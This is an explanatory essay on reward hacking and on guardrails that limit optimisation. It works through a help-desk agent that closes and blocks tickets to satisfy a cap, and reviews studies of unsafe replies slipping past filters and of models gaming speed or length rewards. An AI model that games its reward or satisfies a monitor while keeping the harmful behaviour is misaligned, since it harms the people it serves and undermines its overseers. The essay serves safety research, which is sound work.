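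| β | χ² | Guaranteed change in value per minute | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 1 | 0.27 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.36 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| No limit | 2.00 | −0.28 | −0.20 |

The guarantee is largest near β = 1, just past the point where the actual value peaks. An agent that fully optimised the penalised objective would resolve tickets 39 percent of the time and send stock replies 61 percent of the time. Its value would be 0.51, compared with 0.40 for the reference policy and 0.20 for unrestricted training.

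A worse proxy lowers the limit on the guaranteed gain, because the penalty more than cancels the increase from the factor 1/r. The guaranteed gain cannot exceed 0.19 · √χ² when r = 0.37, compared with 0.63 · √χ² when r = 0.9. Designers can estimate r for a reward model from its errors. If the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε.

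Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy would raise both returns, but the bound never guarantees an improvement over the reference policy. An agent that maximises the penalised objective still can't do worse than the reference policy, provided that the values of r and χ² are correct.

### Why the usual KL penalty is weaker

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, using chi-squared rather than KL divergence.

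In a long task, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. For example, one glucose controller learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy because its proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. This small difference left the simulated patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee against such harm. In the proof, the agent can leave a good state for a bad one but can never return. With a discount factor of 0.99, suppose the agent's chance of leaving rises from 1 to 2 percent a step. The action probabilities have hardly changed, but the good state's share of the time spent in the two states falls from a half to a third.

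The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply to a prompt. They can differ once a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its actions then affect what it sees next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this difference to matter for future agents, and many language models now use tools or hold long conversations.

Chi-squared divergence also penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, each occurrence adds about 7 (the logarithm of 1,000) to the KL divergence but about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

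This provides a reply to Kwa and colleagues' objection that heavy-tailed proxy scores let a policy escape the KL penalty. The table adds the chi-squared divergence to the earlier example, in which both policies raised the average score by at least 10:

| Policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000, once in 100 times | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Scores above a million, once in 100,000 times | 0.0003 | 100 million |

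As the policy relies on rarer, higher scores, the KL penalty vanishes but the chi-squared penalty becomes a thousand times larger. More generally, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy gain is at most σ_proxy · √χ², so a policy with a small chi-squared divergence can't have a huge proxy gain. But if the tail is so heavy that the proxy's variance is infinite, the correlation r is undefined and the bound doesn't limit the proxy gain.

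### Four test settings

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the five settings they had used for their definition. The table shows the median true return over five runs for every setting except the tomato-watering gridworld.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
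| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, every agent did better than its reference policy, although for the language model the advantage over the ordinary KL penalty was small. In traffic and glucose control, the penalised agent achieved about 85 percent of the improvement possible from training on the true reward. It achieved only 11 percent in the pandemic setting, where the proxy left out the political cost of lockdown decisions. The penalty could prevent the agent from exploiting that omission but gave it no information about the missing cost.

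These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers found by looking at the true return. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who can't measure the true return can't do this. But the chi-squared and occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, which makes a poor choice less likely.

The chi-squared divergence also has to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio μ/μ_ref. Liu and colleagues found that the original training program updated this network too rarely, so the agent could still visit states and actions that the reference policy never visits, and the bound doesn't cover those states and actions.

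In the tomato gridworld, the true return was between 0.1 and 0.8 at all nine strengths calculated from the formula for λ, one for each value of r, compared with 6.0 for the reference policy. If the divergence estimates had been exact, the theorem should have prevented this, at least for the lowest values of r. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the network estimates the divergence.

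### Training against the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues also propose a more cautious method. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds like a difficult search, but the worst case has a formula. If G is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain in the worst case is

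r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

This resembles the earlier bound, but the agent doesn't pay for the part of its movement that lies directly along the proxy. At the help desk, the formula gives +0.04 at β = 1 and −0.20 for an agent that sends only stock replies, which are exactly the actual changes. The match is so close because, with three actions, only two true rewards have the right mean, spread and correlation:

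| Action | Actual value to customers | The other possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve a ticket | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Send a stock reply | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Wait | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Neither the proxy nor its correlation rules out the second column, even though it is absurd for customers to love stock replies and dislike solutions. The cautious agent therefore resolves 40 percent of the time and sends stock replies the other 60 percent, because any other mixture would do worse under one of the two rewards. Early stopping chose the same policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty came within a percentage point of it. The company can't get beyond a value of about 0.52 with any of these methods unless it learns more about what customers want.

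In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the method improved the worst case in most settings, and its actual true return was roughly comparable with that of the earlier penalty. It was better in the pandemic setting and worse in traffic and for the language model. The choice of r mattered enormously. They trained agents with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Setting | Reference policy | Chosen r | True return at chosen r | Lowest true return at any r | Values of r that beat the reference policy |
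|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 | −750 | −1,428 | 2 of 9 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | 0.7 | −11.0 | −19.3 | 3 of 9 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | 0.9 | −48.2 | −169.3 | 3 of 9 |
| Tomato gridworld | 6.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 5 of 9 |

Most values of r did worse than the reference policy. Encouragingly, the researchers chose a good value in all four settings by using the calculated worst case, without the true reward. But they concede that there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown. They suggest estimating it from a sample of behaviour for which people have supplied the true reward, and using the lower end of the confidence interval.

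If designers know which features matter but not how much each counts, they can rule out many absurd rewards. Liu and colleagues' second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It raised the true return in the pandemic setting to −9.9, the best of the methods they compared. Designers can also use the worst-case weights to see which features the agent's policy handles badly. But this version lost some of its advantage when the evaluation included features missing from training.

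*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) replaces the single number r with local estimates of uncertainty. The agent gives less weight to a reward when its value estimates disagree, or when the people who rated that behaviour disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking in tests with simulated annotators. The method assumes that the reward is wrong mainly where there is disagreement. It wouldn't work for the help desk, because everyone agrees on how many tickets the agent closed.

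### Very capable agents

Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason to limit optimisation even for a carefully designed proxy. Their first theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that a proxy fixed in advance must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward for a fully capable agent to perform safely. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which such an agent could bring about any one outcome, and D grows with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome.

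The division by p arises because the agent may be unable to bring about the outcome the designers like best. The proxy must then also be right about the next-best outcomes, down to the first one the agent can achieve. For a coding agent that maintains an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suppose that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that the list of such outcomes runs to millions or billions.

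Those figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. Describing an outcome completely may take terabytes, but if one outcome in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to identify a safe one. Even with a billion outcomes on the list, the theorem would then require at most a few gigabytes. The theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than one in a million. A second theorem allows the designers' knowledge to generalise perfectly across groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain just as large.

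Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. The agent starts from the policies that are best for an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the true reward, then favours those with a higher proxy return, by the same exponential rule as the help-desk agent. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure give a better result than no optimisation. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may really be better than others.

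A small amount of optimisation pressure helps if the proxy and true returns have a positive covariance among the starting policies, and a proxy needs very little information to meet this condition. The gain could be tiny, though, and the theorem doesn't give the right amount of pressure or apply to every proxy. Marklund and colleagues mention early stopping and staying close to a reference policy as practical ways to limit capability, but note that both also limit how much good the agent can do. They suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, which their theorems don't cover.

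### Closeness or a second measure?

Limits on optimisation need an estimate of how good the proxy is, and most also need a trusted reference policy, but a cap on a correlated measure needs neither. With reopened tickets capped at 0.2 a minute, the help-desk agent delivers a value of 1.00 instead of about 0.52. The cap achieves more because reopened tickets show that stock replies often leave problems unsolved, which the proxy does not show. This information makes the absurd reward in the table above very unlikely.

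But the company has to think of counting reopened tickets, and the count has to reveal the harm. Singha notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward. Staying close to a reference policy can protect against harms that nobody thought of. Suppose the company's staff had spent half their time resolving tickets and half waiting, and had never sent a stock reply. Any policy that sends one would have infinite chi-squared divergence from the staff's policy, so the agent can't gain from stock replies even if nobody has considered them. With a mild penalty, it would resolve every ticket.

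If the staff had never written a help page, the same penalty would also stop the agent from writing one that solved a common problem for everyone, whereas a cap on reopened tickets would allow it.

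## When does the guardrail itself fail, and how can its measure be chosen and checked?

The cap on reopened tickets has looked good so far partly because the help-desk agent had only three actions. It could reduce reopened tickets only by solving more problems or doing less work. Suppose the ticket software also has a button that closes a ticket and blocks the customer from reopening it.

| Action | Closed (proxy reward) | Value to customers (true objective) | Reopened (correlated measure) |
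|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve a ticket | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Send a stock reply | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close and block | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

A blocked customer still has the original problem and can no longer reply, so the value is negative. A few tickets still count as reopened because some customers reply before the block takes effect.

With no cap, the agent ignores the new button, since stock replies close slightly more tickets. The cap changes that.

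| Limit on reopened tickets per minute | Best policy for the proxy | Tickets closed per minute | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Send only stock replies | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | Block 64% of the time, send stock replies 36% | 1.44 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | Block 86% of the time, send stock replies 14% | 1.41 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | Block every ticket | 1.40 | −0.50 |

Before the button existed, limits of 0.35 and 0.2 gave customers values of 0.80 and 1.00, respectively. With the button, both limits leave customers worse off than no limit. For any limit between 0.1 and 0.8, the value per minute equals the limit minus 0.6, so a stricter limit does more harm.

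The agent blocks because blocking meets the limit on reopened tickets with the smallest loss of closed ones. Replacing a minute of stock replies with a minute of resolving avoids 0.6 reopened tickets but closes 0.5 fewer, a loss of 0.83 closed tickets for each reopened ticket avoided. Replacing it with a minute of blocking avoids 0.7 and closes only 0.1 fewer, a loss of 0.14 for each. Because a minute of blocking closes more tickets than a minute of resolving and leads to fewer reopened ones, no limit on reopened tickets could make this agent resolve anything, and neither could a penalty of any weight.

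The limit of 0.35 passes both tests suggested earlier for a safety condition, because the best policy for customers complies with it and the policy that closes the most tickets violates it. But neither test covers the policy the agent adopts in response to the limit. To check that policy, the designers have to train an agent under the limit and measure its performance on the true objective.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that developers who are unsure of a guardrail's limit could start with a loose one and let the system tighten it automatically. At this help desk, each tightening step from 0.8 down to 0.1 would hurt customers while the count of reopened tickets improved.

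The number of reopened tickets is also a proxy, in this case for unsolved problems. Limiting it pushes the agent to reduce the count in whatever way gives up the least proxy reward. If staff only resolve tickets or send stock replies, the correlation between reopened tickets and value is −1, so a low count indicates high value. The capped agent only blocks and sends stock replies, and under its policy the correlation is +1, so a low count indicates low value.

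### How selection finds a filter's mistakes

A guardrail can also fail because it makes occasional mistakes, without any obvious trick like the block button. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study best-of-N sampling with a filter added. A safety model discards any of the N replies that it classifies as unsafe, and the program returns the remaining reply with the highest score from a reward model. They call it safety hacking when the returned reply has passed the safety model but is actually unsafe.

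How often this happens depends on how many unsafe replies pass the filter and how highly the reward model scores them. In the paper's simplest simulation, 39 percent of replies are safe and accepted, 60 percent are correctly rejected, and 1 percent are unsafe but accepted. The reward model's errors are five times as large for the unsafe accepted replies as for the safe ones. With the same filter, 2.3 percent of the returned replies are unsafe when there is one candidate, and 99.96 percent are unsafe when there are 8,192.

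A low error rate is therefore little protection. In the worst case, the reward model prefers the mistakenly accepted replies to every safe one. If they make up a share ε of all replies, the chance of returning one is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε at one in a thousand, 3,000 candidates are enough to make that chance 95 percent.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 replies to each of 714 test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier to decide which were really unsafe. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned replies that were unsafe rose from 9.1 to 13.4 percent. When they ranked the same replies with a different reward model, the share fell to 6.8 percent. An audit of the filter alone would have given the same result in both cases, so designers should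 test a guardrail together with the reward it is meant to restrain.

Wachi and colleagues also show that a chi-squared limit, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues place on training, bounds the increase however many candidates there are. But the limit can't remove unsafe replies that the filter has already accepted. With the second reward model, their method with the limit did slightly worse than plain selection, at 8.7 percent.

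The experiment selects among finished replies, so the model cannot learn from the filter. But training a model against a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor while keeping the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

### Measures within the agent's reach

Blocking changes the number of reopened tickets without solving anyone's problem. Li and colleagues produced a similar failure with running time, a measure that many engineers monitor. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to write programs, with equal rewards for passing the tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. Average running time fell to 12 milliseconds, compared with 359 when they rewarded only correctness. But the share of problems solved in four attempts fell from 32.5 to 9.6 percent, because most of the fast programs were wrong.

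We can look for such openings before training by drawing a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from the agent's decision to the things it affects, and from those to the agent's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent can raise its reward by influencing a particular variable. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing the opinions, even though its designers don't want it to.

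The incentive requires a chain of arrows from the decision to the variable and another from the variable to the reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that the agent can't influence the variable without the first chain, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that influencing it gains the agent nothing without the second.

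As long as the help desk merely counts reopened tickets, the count has no connection to the agent's reward. A penalty or a learned multiplier creates one. The company can't solve this by choosing a measure that the agent has no influence over, because that measure wouldn't respond to the agent's bad work either. It needs a measure that the agent can influence only through the harm:

agent's action → unsolved problem → measure

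The block button gives the action a second, direct way to affect the measure. A good measure is therefore a consequence of the harm and is recorded by something the agent doesn't operate.

For example, the company could count how often customers contact it again about the same problem by any route, including phone. Suppose the count per minute of the agent's work is 0.2 for resolving, 0.8 for stock replies and 1.3 for blocking, since blocked customers phone the company. Under a limit on this count, blocking no longer helps the agent comply, so it behaves exactly as it did under the cap on reopened tickets before the block button existed.

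This measure has its own weaknesses. Some customers give up without calling, and a faulty product could raise the number of calls however well the agent works. If the company later lets the agent also answer the telephone, the agent gains a new way to influence the count. The diagram also depends on what the designers know. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent has no such incentive if the diagram contains no suitable chain of arrows, but designers who had forgotten the block button would have left it out of the diagram.

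### Keeping a measure out of the reward

Designers can also remove the other connection by observing a measure without rewarding or penalising the agent for it. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that the operators of a learning system keep up to date after its release. One entry lists oversight metrics, such as differences in performance between demographic groups, that are relevant to supervising the system but are not part of its reward. The operators must explain why each metric is left out of the reward and why it needs watching.

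The report also lists events that should prompt a review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a designated group of affected people demanding an audit. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, one question is which outputs would lead its designers to take it offline. A log records what changed after each review and why.

An oversight metric limits an agent only when someone acts on it, but acting on it can create pressure to optimise the metric itself. Suppose the company trains an agent, checks repeat contacts, and retrains with different settings whenever the number is too high. After many rounds, it may end up with an agent that keeps the number low for the wrong reason, even though no agent was ever rewarded for doing so. Gilbert and colleagues' template partly accounts for this by requiring designers to list any metric they use to tune the system with the performance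 metrics, even if it isn't in the reward. Using a metric to decide when to switch an agent off and investigate puts much less pressure on it than using it to select among a hundred agents.

### Errors shared with the reward

Some measures fail because they are wrong in the same situations as the reward. The clearest example is a measure taken from the reward function itself, as Saxena and colleagues suggest for operating systems.

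The shared error is harder to notice when the reward and the guardrail are separate models. Suppose customers rate each reply as soon as they read it, before trying the advice. A reward model trained on those ratings would overrate confident but useless replies, and so would a second model trained on the same ratings as a monitor. Their agreement would be almost no evidence that the advice works. Developers sometimes combine several reward models, hoping their errors will cancel out. Li and colleagues note that such models share systematic errors, so combining them reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

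A second source of information is more useful than a second model. Repeat contacts depend on whether the advice worked, which customers don't know when they rate the reply. This independence matters for other methods too. Engineers could combine Singha's method for uncertain rewards with safety constraints, but the method assumes that the designers have specified those constraints correctly.

Osei used a check that can reveal a bad measure before any training. In the cleaning gridworld, where a robot can deliver dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, Osei wrote one policy that always delivers and one that always hides. Over 20 random layouts, the two policies averaged almost the same sensor score, 23.9 and 24.0, although the first delivered an average of 3.6 patches of dirt and the second delivered none. Osei ran the check to confirm that the sensor was a flawed reward, but the result would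 also rule it out as a guardrail.

The same check on reopened tickets gives a mixed result. The measure separates resolving from stock replies (0.2 against 0.8), but it ranks blocking slightly ahead of resolving (0.1 against 0.2). Anyone who had thought of blocking would have found this problem in a few minutes. The check can reject a measure but can't show that one is safe, because it covers only the kinds of cheating that someone thought to list.

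### Correlations learned from old behaviour

Suppose the company has years of records from staff who resolved some tickets and sent stock replies to others. The records fit a straight line exactly:

value per minute = 1.27 − 1.33 × reopened per minute

At a limit of 0.35, the line predicts a value of 0.80, but the agent with the block button gets −0.25. Collecting more of the old records wouldn't help, because nobody on the staff had ever blocked a customer.

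The remedy is to measure the true objective under the new policy. Measuring it for every customer is too expensive, but a sample may be enough. If the value of a minute's work has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 randomly chosen minutes has a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to easily distinguish 0.80 from −0.25. The company would have to contact the customers itself, including those who can no longer reply, and repeat the check as training changes the policy.

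A small sample will probably miss rare disasters. If one ticket in a thousand leads to serious harm, a sample of 100 will contain no such ticket about 90 percent of the time. Sampling also requires someone who can judge the true objective, even if doing so is slow and expensive.

Even a new policy's effect on the guardrail measure can be hard to predict. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) considers a ride-hailing company that offers drivers extra pay in certain zones. The offer draws drivers away from neighbouring zones, so the plan that produces the most trips may leave fewer cars where riders already wait longest. The company sets a guardrail on the number of trips lost in those underserved zones.

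It has records from half-hour periods in which it assigned the extra pay to zones at random. But a new plan may leave a particular zone without extra pay while four of its six neighbours have it, and the records may contain few or no periods with that arrangement. In a simulation based on 3.1 million New York trips, six months of records allowed direct estimates for only 17 to 19 percent of the plans.

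The company can fill the gaps with data from similar periods, but this introduces an error that differs from plan to plan. If it then picks the most attractive plan that looks safe, it tends to pick one whose harm has been underestimated. In a scenario where only underserved zones lost trips to their neighbours, Kim and colleagues used the estimates without adjusting them, and 16 percent of the chosen plans broke the guardrail.

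Their own method generates the plans from one half of the records and evaluates them on the other half. From each plan's estimated effect, it subtracts a limit on the error from using similar periods, then a margin for chance wide enough to cover all the plans at once. If no plan passes, the company keeps its current arrangement. Of the method's 3,571 choices, 2 broke the guardrail (0.06 percent), but in about a quarter of the runs it chose no plan. The protection also depends on modeling correctly how zones affect each other, and it can fail if drivers respond to offers further away than the model assumes.

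Here the guardrail measured the harm itself, so the company only had to estimate it well. The help desk would also have to check that reopened tickets still meant what they used to.

### Calibrating a cheap indicator

Designers often have an indicator they can read at every step, and an accurate measure of loss that is too slow to use while the agent is working. They can use the accurate measure in advance to work out how much loss each indicator reading corresponds to. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents that play the Atari game BeamRider.

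The accurate measure is the average reward an agent would lose if it took n random actions before returning to its own policy. Replaying the game many times from the same moment gives an estimate of this loss. The quick indicator is the gap between the agent's ratings of its best and worst available actions. A wide gap suggests that a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

The calibration works as follows:

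1. Run 1,000 episodes, pick a moment in each, and record the indicator and the measured loss for different numbers of random actions.
2. For each reading of the indicator, find the loss that 95 percent of cases stay below.
3. Choose a tolerable loss, and look up how many random actions the agent could take before the chance of exceeding it reaches 5 percent. This number is the safety margin.

During the game, a program only has to read the indicator and check the table. With a tolerable loss of 0.5, one of the two agents had an average margin of about 3 random actions, which shrank to about 0.5 just before its ship was destroyed.

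The indicator was useful but missed many losses. It was in its top 5 percent of values just before 47 percent of one agent's losses and 22 percent of the other's. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that a person who supervised only 5 percent of the first agent's decisions could prevent about half of its errors. That person would have to know a better move, and would still miss the errors that happened when the indicator was lower.

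The method needs a simulator that can return to a saved moment or replay the same events exactly. Its table applies to one policy, so it would need recalibrating after further training. The biggest difficulty for our purpose is that the method measures loss in the agent's own reward. At the help desk, that loss would be fewer closed tickets, so the table would count every departure from stock replies as a loss.

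The company could instead calibrate the limit against sampled customer value. For example, it could measure how bad the service was in the worst 5 percent of cases at each level of repeat contacts, and set the limit accordingly. The sample should also come from the trained agent's behaviour, because an agent with a wrong reward errs in a consistent direction, which random mistakes model poorly.

### Harm that appears too late

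Measures that are hard to fake are often slow. A customer may not call back for a week, by which time the agent has sent thousands of similar replies. An early indicator, such as a message within minutes saying the advice didn't work, gives an earlier warning. But the agent may find it easier to manipulate, for example by asking customers to wait a day before replying. The company could use the early indicator to decide when the fallback policy takes over, and the slower count of repeat calls to check every week whether the early indicator still works.

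In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) compare guardrails for a simulated car that a language model steers past obstacles. Most guardrails for language models learn from labels for whether an output looks safe, while theirs learns from what happens after the output. During training in the simulator, it receives the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge and learns to predict how close the car will come to a crash even with the best possible steering from then on. It also learns a recovery policy, a fallback that steers the car away from danger.

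The table shows how often different recovery policies reached the goal safely when they drove the whole way themselves.

| What the recovery policy learned from | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Later outcomes in the simulator | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Labels from a controller that knew every exact position | 81.9% | 16.2% |

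The third row slightly complicates the case for training on outcomes, because labels for single actions worked very well when they came from a controller that knew the consequences. The language model judged those consequences badly, so its labels were much worse.

Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Combining it with the recovery policy in the third row hardly raised the success rate, because the monitor often warned too late to prevent a crash. Without a recovery policy, this monitor had the lowest failure rate of all, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, whereas a real car at high speed can't stop instantly.

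The outcome-trained guardrail was also too optimistic. It detected only 56 percent of the actions that led to failures its recovery policy couldn't prevent. It needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is unavailable for many tasks. A help desk's guardrail would have to learn from records of past customers, which don't include tricks the agent has yet to discover.

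### Using several measures

Some harm never affects the chosen measure. For example, a customer who gives up and moves to a competitor doesn't reopen the ticket or call. The obvious response is to limit cancellations as well, and perhaps refunds and complaints. An agent then has to find a way of cheating that satisfies every limit, which is usually harder.

Even with a guardrail, gaming the reward can be easier than doing the task. In one experiment with mathematics problems, Li and colleagues rewarded an answer only when it was both correct and short. Qwen3-4B still gave nine-token guesses, some of which happened to be right. It solved 21.9 percent of test problems, about a third as many as when they rewarded only correctness.

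Using several measures also makes it harder to approve a good agent. Companies know this problem from A/B tests, in which they give a new version of a product to a random group of users and compare them with users of the old version. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rules that the music-streaming company Spotify uses to decide whether to release a change.

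Spotify tests its guardrail metrics for non-inferiority, which means it requires convincing evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. An ordinary test looks for convincing evidence of harm, and a small experiment can easily miss real harm. For instance, if a change aims to increase the time people spend listening to music, the company may require evidence that podcast listening hasn't fallen by more than the margin. A change must significantly improve at least one success metric and pass the non-inferiority test on every guardrail metric. Spotify also checks for significant deterioration in any metric, and for signs that the experiment itself went wrong, such as an unexpected split of users between the two groups.

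Because every guardrail must pass, adding more of them doesn't increase the chance of approving a harmful change. If each test wrongly passes a change at the margin 5 percent of the time, the chance of passing all ten is still at most 5 percent. The cost falls on harmless changes. If each of ten independent tests has an 80 percent chance of passing a harmless change, the chance of passing them all is

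0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Schultzberg and colleagues recommend designing each guardrail test to be more likely to pass a good change. To approve a good change 80 percent of the time with ten guardrails, each test must pass it about 98 percent of the time, which takes more than twice as many users as passing it 80 percent of the time. A company without that many users may have to choose fewer metrics or wider margins.

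The help desk could test a newly trained agent in the same way before release. The experiment runs the new agent on real customers, so the company would not have to predict its reopened tickets from old records. But if the old agent had sent only stock replies, an agent trained to stay below 0.2 reopened tickets a minute would easily pass a non-inferiority test on that metric. To detect the blocked customers, the company would need to also measure repeat contacts, or ask a random sample of customers whether their problem had gone away.
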